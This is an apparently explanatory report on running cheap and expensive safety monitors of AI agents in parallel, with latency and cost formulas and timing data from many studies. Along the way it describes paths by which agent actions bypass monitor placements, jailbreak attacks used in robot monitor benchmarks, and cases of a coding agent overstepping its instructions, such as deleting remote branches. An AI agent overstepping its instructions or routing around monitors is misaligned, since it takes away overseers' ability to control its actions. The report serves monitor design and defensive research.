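# Running expensive and cheap monitors of AI agents in parallel to reduce delay

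## AI agents, their monitors and the delay that checking adds

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by running shell commands, sending web requests, editing files or making payments. Because some of these actions can do damage, developers often place a judge, also called a monitor, between the agent and its tools. A judge is a separate program or model that reads a proposed action and returns a verdict of allow or block. A cheap judge, such as a fixed rule or a small classifier, takes a fraction of a second. A deep judge, usually a strong model that reasons before it answers, may take several seconds.

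The usual arrangement is a cascade, in which the cheap judge reads every action and the deep judge reads only what the cheap judge flags. With an early start, the deep judge begins before anyone knows whether its verdict will be needed. This may shorten the agent's wait, but it sometimes wastes computation. No published study has measured this scheme end to end, so the evidence consists of measurements of its parts, with calculations to fill the gaps.

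### The agent loop and the places for a judge

The model inside an agent produces only text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and its own instructions and sends it to the model. The model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and finishes with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop continues until the model writes a message to the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

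Suppose a user tells such an agent to clean up old branches in a code repository. A branch in Git, a version-control program, is a named line of work, and teams keep shared copies of their branches on a server. The agent lists the branches on the server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones, and proposes a command that deletes every match. This case is adapted from the incident log of Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three reasons for blocking the command: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

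A judge can read that command before it runs, while the agent continues working, or after the task is over. If the judge reads it before it runs, the agent has to wait for the verdict. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) avoids that wait by using a proxy to copy the stream of events to the judge while the agent goes on calling its tools. The judge then gives its verdict before the final reply reaches the user. The paper argues that long tasks involve dozens or hundreds of serial tool calls, so checking each one would slow the interaction noticeably. This approach works for a reply that contains a leaked password, but the branches would already be deleted by the time the judge gave its verdict.

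Checks of the finished record come later still. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that these checks help with auditing and learning but cannot prevent harm during the run. They can also miss harm that has already happened. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a software test passes if it does not cover the part of a file that the agent corrupted, and that no human can audit every action of a fast agent. That paper is concerned with agents that make mistakes, not malicious ones, but a check after the run is too late to prevent harm from either.

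Starting a judge earlier helps only if the judge also sits on the route that the action takes. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions reach their effects and works out which of them each common monitor placement covers. A simple gateway reads the requests that the harness sends over the web to tool servers. If the agent deletes the branches through such a server, a judge at the gateway sees the request. If the agent instead runs a shell command that opens its own network connection, the command bypasses the gateway unless the deployment also blocks direct connections. By the paper's analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every placement except the operating-system kernel, though its test runs exercised only four paths.

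### Cheap and deep judges

Human approval is the older form of checking, and people tire of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code, which suggests that many click without reading. Automated judges avoid this fatigue, but their checks take time.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a cheap judge that outputs a single token, allow or block, so it spends nearly all of its running time reading the prompt. Its latency budget allowed checking to add at most 100 milliseconds for nine calls in ten. Under loads of 5 to 50 requests per second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten finished within about 61 milliseconds.

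*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compared two judges on the same task, timing 277 steps of an agent that took 3.75 seconds per step on its own. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, took 0.15 seconds and returned only a label, safe or unsafe. Safety Sentry, the paper's own judge, took 1.57 seconds and wrote about 78 tokens, giving a decision, a reason and sometimes a question for the human. Safety Sentry would add more than two and a half minutes across 100 serial steps.

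A cascade avoids most of that delay. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) puts two layers of fast checks ahead of a model that takes 1.2 seconds per call. The fast layers settle most decisions about actions and pass only 3.1% to the model, a share known as the flag rate. Judging then takes an average of 0.073 seconds per task, compared with 2.4 seconds if the model read every action. However, an action that reaches the model still waits the full 1.2 seconds. Starting the model early is meant to shorten those few long waits.

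Judges also make two kinds of mistakes. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they block, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that they allow. In Claude Code, the cheap judge answers with one token and is told to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic found that on 10,000 real tool calls, the cheap judge alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The deep judge rechecks the flagged actions with written reasoning, which lowers the rate to 0.4%. When both judges flag a harmless action, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it receives the reason for the block and looks for another way.

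### Reversible and irreversible actions

How long an agent should wait for a check before acting depends largely on whether the action can be undone. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, calls an effect reversible if the program that runs the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. File edits that the program buffers before saving are reversible by this definition, but sent emails and deletions on a remote store that the program does not control are not.

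Whether a deleted branch can be recovered can depend on the server. Klerks (2022) observed in *Keep reflogs for deleted (remote tracking) branches?*, on the Git developers' mailing list, that Git appears to keep no log entries for a branch after its deletion, even with logging at its fullest setting. Some servers, however, keep their own records. Atlassian's *How to restore a deleted branch* explains how a Bitbucket server user can find the branch's last commit (saved version) in the push logs and recreate the branch from it. A judge that is given only the deletion command therefore cannot determine whether the deletion is permanent.

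*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action, so that a user can roll back a mistake the judges missed. For the branches, a local copy of each one, kept by the harness, would probably be enough. The paper claims rollback works only for resources under the system's own control, and it recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside that control.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, built an agent around the same distinction. A small model drafts the steps and runs read-only calls immediately, but a strong model must review the draft before the first action that would change anything. They argue that checking earlier uses the strong model on steps the system could still undo, and that checking later is too late. In the branch example, the agent would list the branches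 and build its pattern without review, and the harness would hold the delete command.

### One deletion, three kinds of overlap

Suppose Llama Guard 3 is the cheap judge and Safety Sentry is the deep judge, with the running times given above, and the agent finishes writing the delete command at time zero. In a cascade, Llama Guard 3 flags the command at 0.15 seconds, and Safety Sentry then starts and returns its verdict at 1.72 seconds. With an early start, both judges begin at zero and Safety Sentry returns its verdict at 1.57 seconds. These figures are calculated from separate measurements; the paper did not test the two judges together.

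Running a cheap judge and a deep judge in parallel saves little time because the pair takes as long as the slower one. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) runs several fast classifiers this way, including one for personal data and one for jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards), and the total delay is that of the slowest. If the deep judge takes ten times as long as the cheap one, running them in parallel instead of in sequence removes only the cheap judge's share of the wait, which is one eleventh.

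Running the judges in parallel may not save even that share in Claude Code's cascade. Both judges read the same prompt except for the last instruction, so the deep judge can reuse almost all of the cheap judge's processing. If the deep judge started at the same time, it would have to process the prompt itself. Since a one-token judge spends most of its time reading the prompt, the deep judge would probably finish hardly any sooner.

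The deep judge can also start while the agent is still writing the action. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured this overlap for chat output, with a safety model running while another model generates text. The judge can keep up more easily when the other model writes slowly. A small Llama model took 9.8 milliseconds per token and a large one took 99.2. An agent's commands are harder to judge early because their most important words may come last. Once the word "delete" has appeared, the judge can begin to work out what the user authorised, but which branches will be deleted depends on the pattern at the end. If the ending changes what the command appears to do, the judge has to start again.

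Finally, the agent could carry on with other work while the harness holds the deletion, such as reading source files or drafting its report to the user. This work must not depend on the deletion, and the harness must be able to discard it after a block. *TomasuLLM* (2026) shows how to keep such work separate by running tool calls ahead in isolated copies of the environment. Their effects become visible only when a validator commits them. The validator mainly checks whether the early work still matches what the agent asks for next, so a safety verdict would have to be added as a condition for committing.

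This last overlap shortens the exposed delay, the part of the check's running time that the agent spends waiting, but the verdict arrives no sooner. The table shows the branch example under each arrangement. The third row assumes that the deep judge starts one second before the command is complete and needs no extra time to process the last words. The fourth row assumes that the agent has at least 1.57 seconds of other work.

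| Arrangement | Deep judge starts | Verdict arrives | Agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 0.15 s | 1.72 s | 1.72 s |
| Deep judge runs beside the cheap judge | 0 s | 1.57 s | 1.57 s |
| Deep judge starts while the agent writes | −1.00 s | 0.57 s | 0.57 s |
| Both judges start together, agent continues with reversible work | 0 s | 1.57 s | 0 s |

The zero in the last row applies only if the harness holds the deletion until the deep judge gives its verdict. Releasing an action means allowing its effects to reach the outside world. If the harness released the deletion at once and the deep judge checked it afterwards, the agent still would not wait, but a block would be a late veto, arriving after the branches had been deleted. A harness also needs a timeout default for when no verdict arrives in time. Metere has the request fail closed when a human reviewer does not answer, so the action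 does not run.

### Sorting actions by risk

Starting the deep check early for every action would cancel the cascade's savings. At the flag rate that *Agent-Sentry* measured, about 97 of every 100 deep checks would be wasted speculation, meaning work started early whose result nobody uses. Proposals therefore start the deep check early only for high-risk actions, where a wrong release does the most harm and the cheap judge is more likely to call for the deep judge anyway.

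Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible. The estimate is rough because a model classified each call in isolation and could not distinguish real actions from simulated ones. All the calls came from one company's customers, and nearly half were for software engineering. Even if the true share were several times higher, starting the expensive monitor early only for irreversible actions would affect a small proportion of calls.

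A filter has to pick out these actions before either judge runs, and it has to be nearly instant to avoid adding much delay. The simplest filter sorts actions by type of tool. Claude Code lets tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check. It also skips the check for edits inside the project folder, since the user can review them through version control, and it sends shell commands and most other actions to the judges. Tool type is a coarse measure, though, because a single shell tool can both list branches and delete them.

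Fixed rules about the text of a command are finer-grained, but it is easy to write them too broadly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. Some relevant facts are also missing from the command itself. For example, uploading code may be routine or a leak depending on who can read the destination, so Anthropic now has its judge check whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

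OpenAI sorts actions mainly by using a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. Actions inside it run freely, and a model reviews requests to step outside. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside, 720 went to review, and the reviewer denied seven. The delete command needs the network, so it would be among the 720, most of which are harmless. Starting reviews early at the sandbox boundary would therefore mean spending most of the effort on actions that end up approved.

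The scheme's value depends partly on whether the time saved justifies the computing. For the branch deletion, the saving ranges from 0.15 seconds to the entire wait, depending on the overlap. The amount of computing wasted depends on how often the cheap judge would have allowed the action on its own.

Starting the deep judge early can also change which actions get through. In a cascade, the deep judge reviews only the actions that the cheap judge flags. With an early start, it also reviews some that the cheap judge allows, and the designer has to decide whether to block those when the deep judge flags them. If the system ignores those flags, the same actions get through as in a cascade, only sooner. If it acts on them, it may block some actions that the cheap judge wrongly allowed, along with some harmless ones. The deep judge is not always the safer of the two. On 52 real cases in which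 Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, Anthropic found a miss rate of 6.6% for the cheap judge alone and 17% for the full cascade, because the deep judge cleared some actions that the cheap judge had rightly flagged.

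## Theory: how much time an early start saves and how much computing it wastes

The delay that a pair of judges adds to an action depends on the cheap judge's running time (t_c), the deep judge's running time (t_d) and the flag rate (q). If both running times are fixed, simple algebra gives the average time an early start saves and the amount of deep judging it wastes.

### Mean delay per action

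In a cascade, every action waits t_c for the cheap judge. A share q of the actions then waits another t_d for the deep judge, so the mean delay is:

t_c + q·t_d

With an early start, both judges begin as soon as the agent finishes writing the action. If the cheap judge allows the action, the harness releases it and cancels the deep judge, so the wait is t_c. If the cheap judge flags the action, the harness waits for the deep verdict, and the wait is the longer of the two running times. The mean delay is:

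(1 − q)·t_c + q·max(t_c, t_d)

Two numbers added together, minus the larger one, leave the smaller one. The early start therefore saves, on average:

q·min(t_c, t_d)

Starting the expensive judge early saves no time on an action that the cheap judge allows, because the action waits t_c either way. On a flagged action, it saves the running time of the faster judge, which is normally the cheap one. Making the cheap judge faster speeds up the cascade and reduces the time that an early start saves.

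Suppose the cheap judge takes 0.3 seconds, the deep judge takes 4 seconds, and the cheap judge flags 8.5% of actions. The times are illustrative; the flag rate is the share of harmless tool calls that the cheap judge in Claude Code flagged. The cascade's mean delay is then 0.3 + 0.085 × 4 = 0.64 seconds. With an early start, it is 0.915 × 0.3 + 0.085 × 4, or about 0.61 seconds. This saves 0.0255 seconds per action, about 4% of the cascade's delay.

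The mean wait describes individual actions poorly. Under both arrangements, 91.5% of actions wait 0.3 seconds, so the median doesn't change. For the other 8.5%, an early start cuts the wait from 4.3 seconds to 4.0, which reduces tail latency by about 7%.

### Wasted deep runs

Computing can be counted in deep runs, where one run is a complete check by the deep judge. A cascade uses q runs per action. With an early start, each flagged action still uses one run, which the cascade would have needed anyway. Each allowed action uses part of a run, because the deep judge works for t_c seconds before the harness cancels it. If the deep judge uses computing at a steady rate, the total per action is:

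q + (1 − q)·t_c/t_d

In the example, this comes to about 0.154 deep runs per action, compared with 0.085 for the cascade. If the harness cannot cancel the deep judge, every action uses one full deep run.

The wasted part is (1 − q)·t_c/t_d, and the time saved is q·t_c when the cheap judge is the faster one. Dividing the waste by the saving gives the number of deep runs wasted for each second saved:

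(1 − q)/(q·t_d)

The cheap judge's running time doesn't affect the ratio of time saved to computing wasted, because a slower cheap judge increases both in the same proportion. The flag rate matters much more. The table repeats the calculation for a group of actions, half of which the cheap judge flags.

| | Flag rate 8.5% | Flag rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, cascade | 0.64 s | 2.30 s |
| Mean delay, early start | 0.61 s | 2.15 s |
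| Deep runs per action, cascade | 0.085 | 0.50 |
| Deep runs per action, early start with cancellation | 0.154 | 0.54 |
| Deep runs per action, early start without cancellation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deep runs wasted per second saved, with cancellation | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Deep runs wasted per second saved, without cancellation | 36 | 3.3 |

Limiting the early start to high-risk actions can save more time for each unit of computing wasted. Suppose that 5% of an agent's actions are risky, such as deletions on a remote server, and that the cheap judge flags half of these and about 6% of the rest, for an overall flag rate of 8.5%. If the harness starts the deep judge early only for the risky actions, it keeps 29% of the time saving and produces less than 3% of the waste that it would by starting early for every action.

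The argument depends on the cheap judge flagging risky actions often. An action can be dangerous in principle and still pass the cheap judge nearly every time, such as a payment to a supplier that the user has named. Starting the deep judge early for such payments would waste almost every deep run, unless the designer also requires a deep verdict for every payment. The formulas should therefore use the probability that the harness will use the deep verdict, which is usually because the cheap judge flagged the action but can also be because of a rule like this one.

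### Requiring the deep verdict every time

If the harness waits for the deep judge on every action, the mean delay is max(t_c, t_d). In the example this is 4 seconds, more than six times the cascade's 0.64, though every action gets a more thorough check. An early start wastes no computing here, because the harness uses every verdict, but it saves only 0.3 seconds compared with running the two judges one after the other.

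Applying the same requirement only to the risky 5% of actions adds little delay overall. Those actions would wait 4 seconds instead of an average of 2.3, which would raise the average over all actions from 0.64 seconds to about 0.73.

### The break-even flag rate

Whether the time saved is worth the waste depends on what a second is worth and what a deep run costs. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a rule for a closely related decision, namely whether to start one step of an agent's workflow on a guess at the previous step's output. If the guess is right with probability P, the early start saves L seconds worth λ dollars each. If it is wrong, the system throws away work that cost C dollars. The expected value is:

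P·L·λ − (1 − P)·C

The rule carries over to judges with one change. The deep judge does not need to guess its input, because the agent has already written the action. The uncertainty is about whether anyone will need the verdict, so P becomes the flag rate q, and L becomes t_c. Setting the expected value to zero gives the break-even flag rate:

q* = C/(C + λ·t_c)

Above q*, the early start saves enough time to justify the computing it wastes. Fareed tested the rule only on synthetic numbers, but the algebra behind it does not depend on them.

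The paper also requires, regardless of expected value, that a system not start early any step whose effects it cannot undo, such as sending an email. A deep judge that only reads text and returns a verdict meets this requirement even when the action it is judging is irreversible, because the harness starts only the judge early and continues to hold the action.

Fareed's examples for the value of time include an analyst paid $100 an hour, or 2.8 cents a second. At that rate, the 0.3 seconds that a flagged action saves are worth 0.83 cents. Suppose the deep judge reads a prompt of 10,000 tokens and writes 300 tokens of reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page in November 2026. A full run therefore costs 4.6 cents, of which 4 cents is for reading the prompt.

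This split makes cancellation save less. When the cheap judge finishes after 0.3 seconds, the deep judge has written at most a few words, but the provider has probably processed the prompt and will presumably charge for it. If so, a cancelled run costs nearly as much as a complete one, and the steady-rate formula overestimates the savings.

A prompt cache stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt so that the provider can reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. Cached tokens for Opus 5.5 cost a twentieth of the usual input price, so reading the 10,000-token prompt from the cache costs 0.2 cents instead of 4. Because new entries go at the end of an agent's record, most of it is often in the cache from the previous check.

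The table gives the break-even flag rate for four models, using Anthropic's prices and those on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. All four rows use the same running times and token counts, so only the prices differ. The cost of a cancelled run covers the whole prompt and 7.5% of the output, the share the judge would write in the first 0.3 seconds of its 4-second run.

| Deep judge | New prompt, run completed | New prompt, run cancelled | Cached prompt, run completed | Cached prompt, run cancelled |
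|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85% | 83% | 49% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 92% | 91% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 92% | 75% | 57% |

At a flag rate of 8.5%, starting any of the three large models early for every action would cost more than the time saved is worth. Starting Haiku 5.5, a small model meant for high-volume tasks, would be worth the cost if its prompt was in the cache. For a group of actions with a flag rate of 50%, starting Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 early would be well worth the cost, but only with both caching and cancellation.

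The value of time is the least certain number in this calculation. With a cached prompt and cancellation, an early start of Opus 5.5 at a flag rate of 8.5% breaks even when a second is worth 8.8 cents, or about $316 an hour. At a flag rate of 50%, it breaks even at about $29 an hour. If the agent works overnight and nobody is waiting, a second saved may be worth almost nothing. Fareed also gives the example of a workflow worth $10 that takes 100 seconds, or 10 cents a second. At that value, even an early start on every action would be barely worth its cost.

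Users who care more about cost can require a margin before starting work early. At the most cost-sensitive setting of Fareed's adjustable method, the expected value must exceed the full cost of the work started early. For the judges, this raises the break-even flag rate from 23% to 45% for Opus 5.5 with caching and cancellation.

The harness also has to estimate the flag rate, ideally for each kind of action separately. Fareed suggests starting from a rough prior and updating it as results come in. For a step that runs only after a rare signal, such as a deep judge in a cascade, he puts the prior at 10% to 20%. Suppose the harness treats the prior as two flags in ten imaginary actions. If the cheap judge then flags 30 of the first 50 remote deletions, the estimate becomes 32 out of 60, or 53%. Older counts should get less weight, because a new model or a reworded instruction can change how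 often the cheap judge flags actions.

### Cancelling a run in practice

Cancellation saves money only if the provider stops charging. According to the *Streaming* guide from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, closing the connection immediately stops processing and billing at some providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. At others, including Google and Amazon Bedrock, the model keeps running and the customer pays for the complete response. The same happens at every provider if the request did not ask for the response to be streamed, or sent piece by piece. A harness that starts deep judges early should therefore stream their output, even though nobody reads it until the verdict.

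If a company runs the deep judge on its own machines, the extra work from an early start takes up their capacity. In the example, an early start with cancellation multiplies the deep judge's workload by 1.8. Machines that were busy 40% of the time under the cascade would be busy 72% of the time, and queues tend to lengthen quickly as machines approach full use. Without cancellation, the workload would rise almost twelvefold, and the same machines could not keep up. The early start saves only 0.3 seconds on a flagged action, so a slightly longer queue for the deep judge would erase the gain.

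### Losing the shared prompt cache

The break-even rule assumes that an early start uses no extra computing when the cheap judge flags the action, because the deep run would have happened anyway. This can be false when the deep judge would otherwise reuse the cheap judge's processing of the prompt, as in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started, so two requests sent at the same moment both process the prompt in full.

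OpenAI charges 1.25 times its normal input price to write a prompt to the cache and usually 0.1 times to read it back. It calculates that using a prompt twice therefore costs 1.35 times the price of processing it once, compared with 2 times without the cache.

For Opus 5.5 and a new prompt of 10,000 tokens, the input for a flagged action costs 5.2 cents with the cascade and 8 cents with the simultaneous start. The extra 2.8 cents saves at most 0.3 seconds, which is worth 0.83 cents at $100 an hour, so the simultaneous start would lose money even if the cheap judge flagged every action.

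Delaying the deep judge until the cache entry exists saves little time over a cascade. The entry becomes available when the first judge starts its response, and a one-token judge finishes almost immediately after that.

The loss is smaller in the middle of a task. If the harness checked the agent's previous action a minute earlier, most of the record is in the cache and both judges can read it at once. They duplicate work only on the text added since then. Anthropic's cache keeps an entry for five minutes by default and renews it at each use, so the full loss applies mainly to the first check of a task and to checks that follow a long pause, such as a slow software build.

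A harness can also load the cache ahead of time, because both companies accept a request that processes a prompt without producing output. It could send this request while the agent is still writing its next action, then start both judges together when the action is complete. For the 10,000-token prompt, one cache write and two cache reads cost 5.4 cents, close to the cascade's 5.2.

The two judges must also use compatible settings to share a cached conversation. On Anthropic's models, changing the reasoning settings between requests makes the cached conversation unusable, so Claude Code changes only the last instruction. Judges with different reasoning settings couldn't share a cache anyway, so an early start would lose no savings from sharing and would compare better with waiting.

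### Buying a faster deep judge instead

Speeding up the deep judge is simpler than starting it early and could save more time. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. If the deep judge spends nearly all of its 4 seconds writing, fast mode could cut that to 1.6 seconds, saving a flagged action 2.4 seconds, compared with at most 0.3 seconds from an early start.

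Switching between normal and fast mode also breaks the cache, so both judges would have to run in fast mode. With a cached prompt and a flag rate of 8.5%, this would add about 0.27 cents per action and save an average of 0.2 seconds, which works out to 1.3 cents per second saved. The early start costs 8.8 cents per second saved under the same assumptions. Fast mode would probably fall short of its maximum speedup, but the difference in cost leaves a wide margin. Shortening the deep judge's reasoning would also save time and would reduce the cost, but it might make the verdicts worse.

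### Exposed delay when the agent keeps working

So far the agent has done nothing while it waits. Suppose instead that it has s seconds of reversible work that does not depend on the action under review. If the deep judge starts at the beginning of that work, the exposed delay is:

max(0, t_d − s)

In the branch example, the agent might spend 3 seconds drafting its report while the harness holds the deletion. A deep judge that takes 4 seconds then delays the agent by 1 second. If the agent has at least 4 seconds of work to do, it does not wait.

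Running the deep judge while the agent continues its own work can save up to the deep judge's entire running time, 4 seconds in the example. Running the two judges side by side can save at most the cheap judge's running time on a flagged action, 0.3 seconds. A slower deep judge makes the overlap with the agent's work more valuable, provided that the agent has enough to do.

Most of this gain comes from letting the agent continue, which a cascade can also do. If the agent has 3 seconds of other work, a flagged action leaves it waiting 4.3 − 3 = 1.3 seconds in a cascade, compared with 1 second after an early start. If it has 4.3 seconds of work, it doesn't wait in either case. The early start is useful between these two cases, when the agent has some work but slightly too little to fill the delay.

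Overlap saves more time when every action gets a deep review. Without overlap, that policy delays each action by 4 seconds. If the agent always had at least 4 seconds of independent work, the policy would add no exposed delay, though it would still require one deep run per action. The agent would then wait less than one that stops for an ordinary cascade.

The amount of independent work varies from action to action, however, so the average can be misleading. Suppose the agent has no independent work after half of its actions and 8 seconds of it after the other half. The average is 4 seconds, which matches the deep judge's running time, but the mean exposed delay is 2 seconds, because the agent waits the full 4 seconds after half of its actions and the surplus work after the others doesn't shorten those waits. An agent that needs each result before it can plan its next step would gain very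 little.

The same formula applies when the deep judge starts while the agent is still writing the action. The overlap s is then the time from the judge's start until the agent finishes writing. If the last part of the action forces the judge to start over, s falls to zero.

### Long tasks

Small delays add up when an agent's actions are checked one after another. Anthropic estimates that developers using permission prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Over 200 checked actions, waiting for a deep verdict every time would add 800 seconds. The cascade in the example adds 128 seconds. An early start reduces this to about 123 seconds but wastes the equivalent of 14 deep runs, or 183 without cancellation.

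A user is also very likely to face the long wait at least once during a long task. If flags occur independently at a rate of 8.5%, a task with 10 checked actions has a 59% chance of at least one flag, and a task with 50 has a 99% chance. An early start would only shorten each wait from 4.3 seconds to 4 seconds.

The totals apply to actions taken one after another. When an agent divides a task among several helpers working at the same time, the task ends when the slowest helper finishes. Saving time on a faster helper's checks does not finish the task sooner, but the wasted runs use just as much computing. A harness could therefore reserve early starts for the slowest helper, if it can tell which one that will be.

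### Waiting for the slowest of several judges

Some systems use more than one deep judge, such as one for leaked data and another for destructive commands. If the harness has to wait for all their verdicts, the delay is as long as the slowest judge takes, so it grows with the number of judges even when they run in parallel.

Suppose each deep judge takes 4 seconds in 95% of checks and 12 seconds in the other 5%, independently of the others. One judge then takes 4.4 seconds on average. With three judges, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.95³, about 14%, and the mean wait for all three is 5.1 seconds. With ten judges, the chance is 40% and the mean wait is 7.2 seconds. If the judges are slow for a shared reason, such as an unusually long prompt, they will tend to be slow on the same actions, and adding judges will lengthen the wait less.

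The harness can avoid much of this wait when it does not need every verdict. If three judges answer the same question and the majority decides, the harness can act as soon as two agree. In the example, two of the three are slow in fewer than 1% of checks, so the mean wait would be about 4.06 seconds if the first two to answer always agreed, which is shorter than the mean wait for a single judge. Sending a second copy of a check only when the first is late relies on the same effect and uses less computing. This shortcut does not work when the judges have different tasks, because an "allow" from the judge that checks for leaked data does not show whether a command is destructive. A "block" from either judge can still end the wait at once.

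## Timing measurements: how long monitors take and how long an agent can wait

Published running times for monitors range from a few microseconds per check for a fixed rule to nearly 23 seconds per task for a model that reasons before every movement of a simulated robot. The tests used different hardware and tasks, and some measured time per check while others measured time per task.

### Rule checks

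A rule check compares an action with a written policy without calling a model. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed 10,000 calls to a filter that searches text for sensitive patterns. The calls took 0.24 milliseconds on average, and 99% finished within about 0.4 milliseconds. The test ran in a single thread with a mock model, so little else competed for the processor.

Rule-based checks run more slowly in a working product than in a test program. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured the same kinds of check in both. In the test program, which kept everything in memory, a permission check took 1 to 2 microseconds and a scan for confidential data took 5 to 7. In the product, the medians were 1.27 and 3.68 milliseconds, more than 500 times as long.

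*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports timings for a fuller check on agents that manage cloud servers. The check looks up the servers' current state, applies the policy, compares the agent's stated reason with the facts and writes a log entry. Across 10,000 simulated requests on an eight-processor Amazon server, the median check took 12.4 milliseconds and 95% finished within 21.7 milliseconds. That is still less than a tenth of the time Llama Guard 3 takes.

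A rule check can save time overall. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested an airline-booking agent with and without a monitor that blocks tool calls if they break formal rules. The median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it. The paper attributes the difference to the agent avoiding long recoveries from bad calls.

### Small classifiers and reasoning judges

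*SAFETY SENTRY* gives the most useful comparison of a fast judge and a more thorough one, because both ran on the same hardware, an NVIDIA A40 GPU. It timed 277 steps from 50 randomly chosen cases, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per step, Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds, and the agent took 3.75 seconds.

Safety Sentry takes ten times as long as Llama Guard 3 because it writes 78 tokens on average, compared with three. It is slower even though it is the smaller of the two judges, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) against Llama Guard 3's 8 billion. Safety Sentry writes its reasoning, then its decision, then an explanation for the user, so a harness that reads the output as it arrives could act a little sooner than 1.57 seconds.

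*StepGuard* (2026) describes another reasoning judge, which took 0.60 seconds and wrote about 196 tokens per check. It wrote more than twice as much as Safety Sentry in less than half the time, so differences in hardware, software or model size must greatly affect speed. Two other judges in the same test, TS-Guard and ShieldAgent-THU, each took about 0.9 seconds, as calculated from the percentages in the paper.

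*Agent-Sentry*'s model judge took an average of 1.2 seconds on two RTX PRO 6000 graphics processors. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Uber's *Persona Guardrail* uses a model of similar design and size, which took a median of 95 milliseconds when Uber was choosing between models. Uber's judge answers with a single token, which probably explains much of the difference. It also reads only chat messages and replies, not the tool calls between them.

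Uber's tests show that a smaller model can be a worse choice for the cheap judge. A 3-billion-parameter model took a median of 81 milliseconds but blocked between a third and a half of harmless messages, while the 95-millisecond model blocked at most 1%. Uber also tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving delays kept them from consistently meeting its 100-millisecond limit.

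None of these tests timed a frontier model as a deep judge, but logs from coding agents allow an estimate. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. It estimates that the models in Codex took about 1.5 seconds to start writing when the input was around 12,000 tokens, and then wrote 74 tokens per second. At that speed, a deep judge that wrote 300 tokens would need about 5.6 seconds. With an input of 185,000 tokens, it would need about 8.4 seconds.

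By the same estimate, a judge that answered in one token would take 1.5 to 2.9 seconds on these models, at least ten times as long as Llama Guard 3. An early start would then save more time on each flagged action, but switching to a faster cheap judge would help much more.

### Debate and step-by-step reasoning in simulated robots

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared six monitors on a simulated household robot whose movements were planned by GPT-4o. The benchmark has 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones, such as starting a fire. The researchers disguised the unsafe tasks with five kinds of attack. The table shows each monitor's average time per safe task, excluding planning and movement, and the share of attacks in which the monitor never stepped in.

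| Monitor | Method | Checking time per task | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | Small classifiers, in eight configurations | 0.12–0.60 s | 33–66% |
| RoboGuard | A model adapts safety rules to the scene | 7.59 s | 82% |
| MADRA | Several models debate the instruction | 9.72 s | 22% |
| RoboSafe | A model reasons before every movement | 22.81 s | 7% |

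The slower monitors did not always catch more attacks. RoboGuard took at least 12 times as long as the classifiers and missed more attacks than any of them, although it often steered the robot away from the harm afterwards by making it plan again. RoboSafe missed the fewest attacks but also blocked 91% of the safe tasks. The robot completed 11% of safe tasks with RoboSafe and 65% without a monitor.

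These times cannot be compared directly with Safety Sentry's 1.57 seconds, which is for a single check. RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds covers all the checks in a task. If a task had ten movements, each check would take about 2.3 seconds. Similarly, StepGuard takes 0.60 seconds per check but 2.53 seconds per task, because its test tasks averaged 4.22 tool calls.

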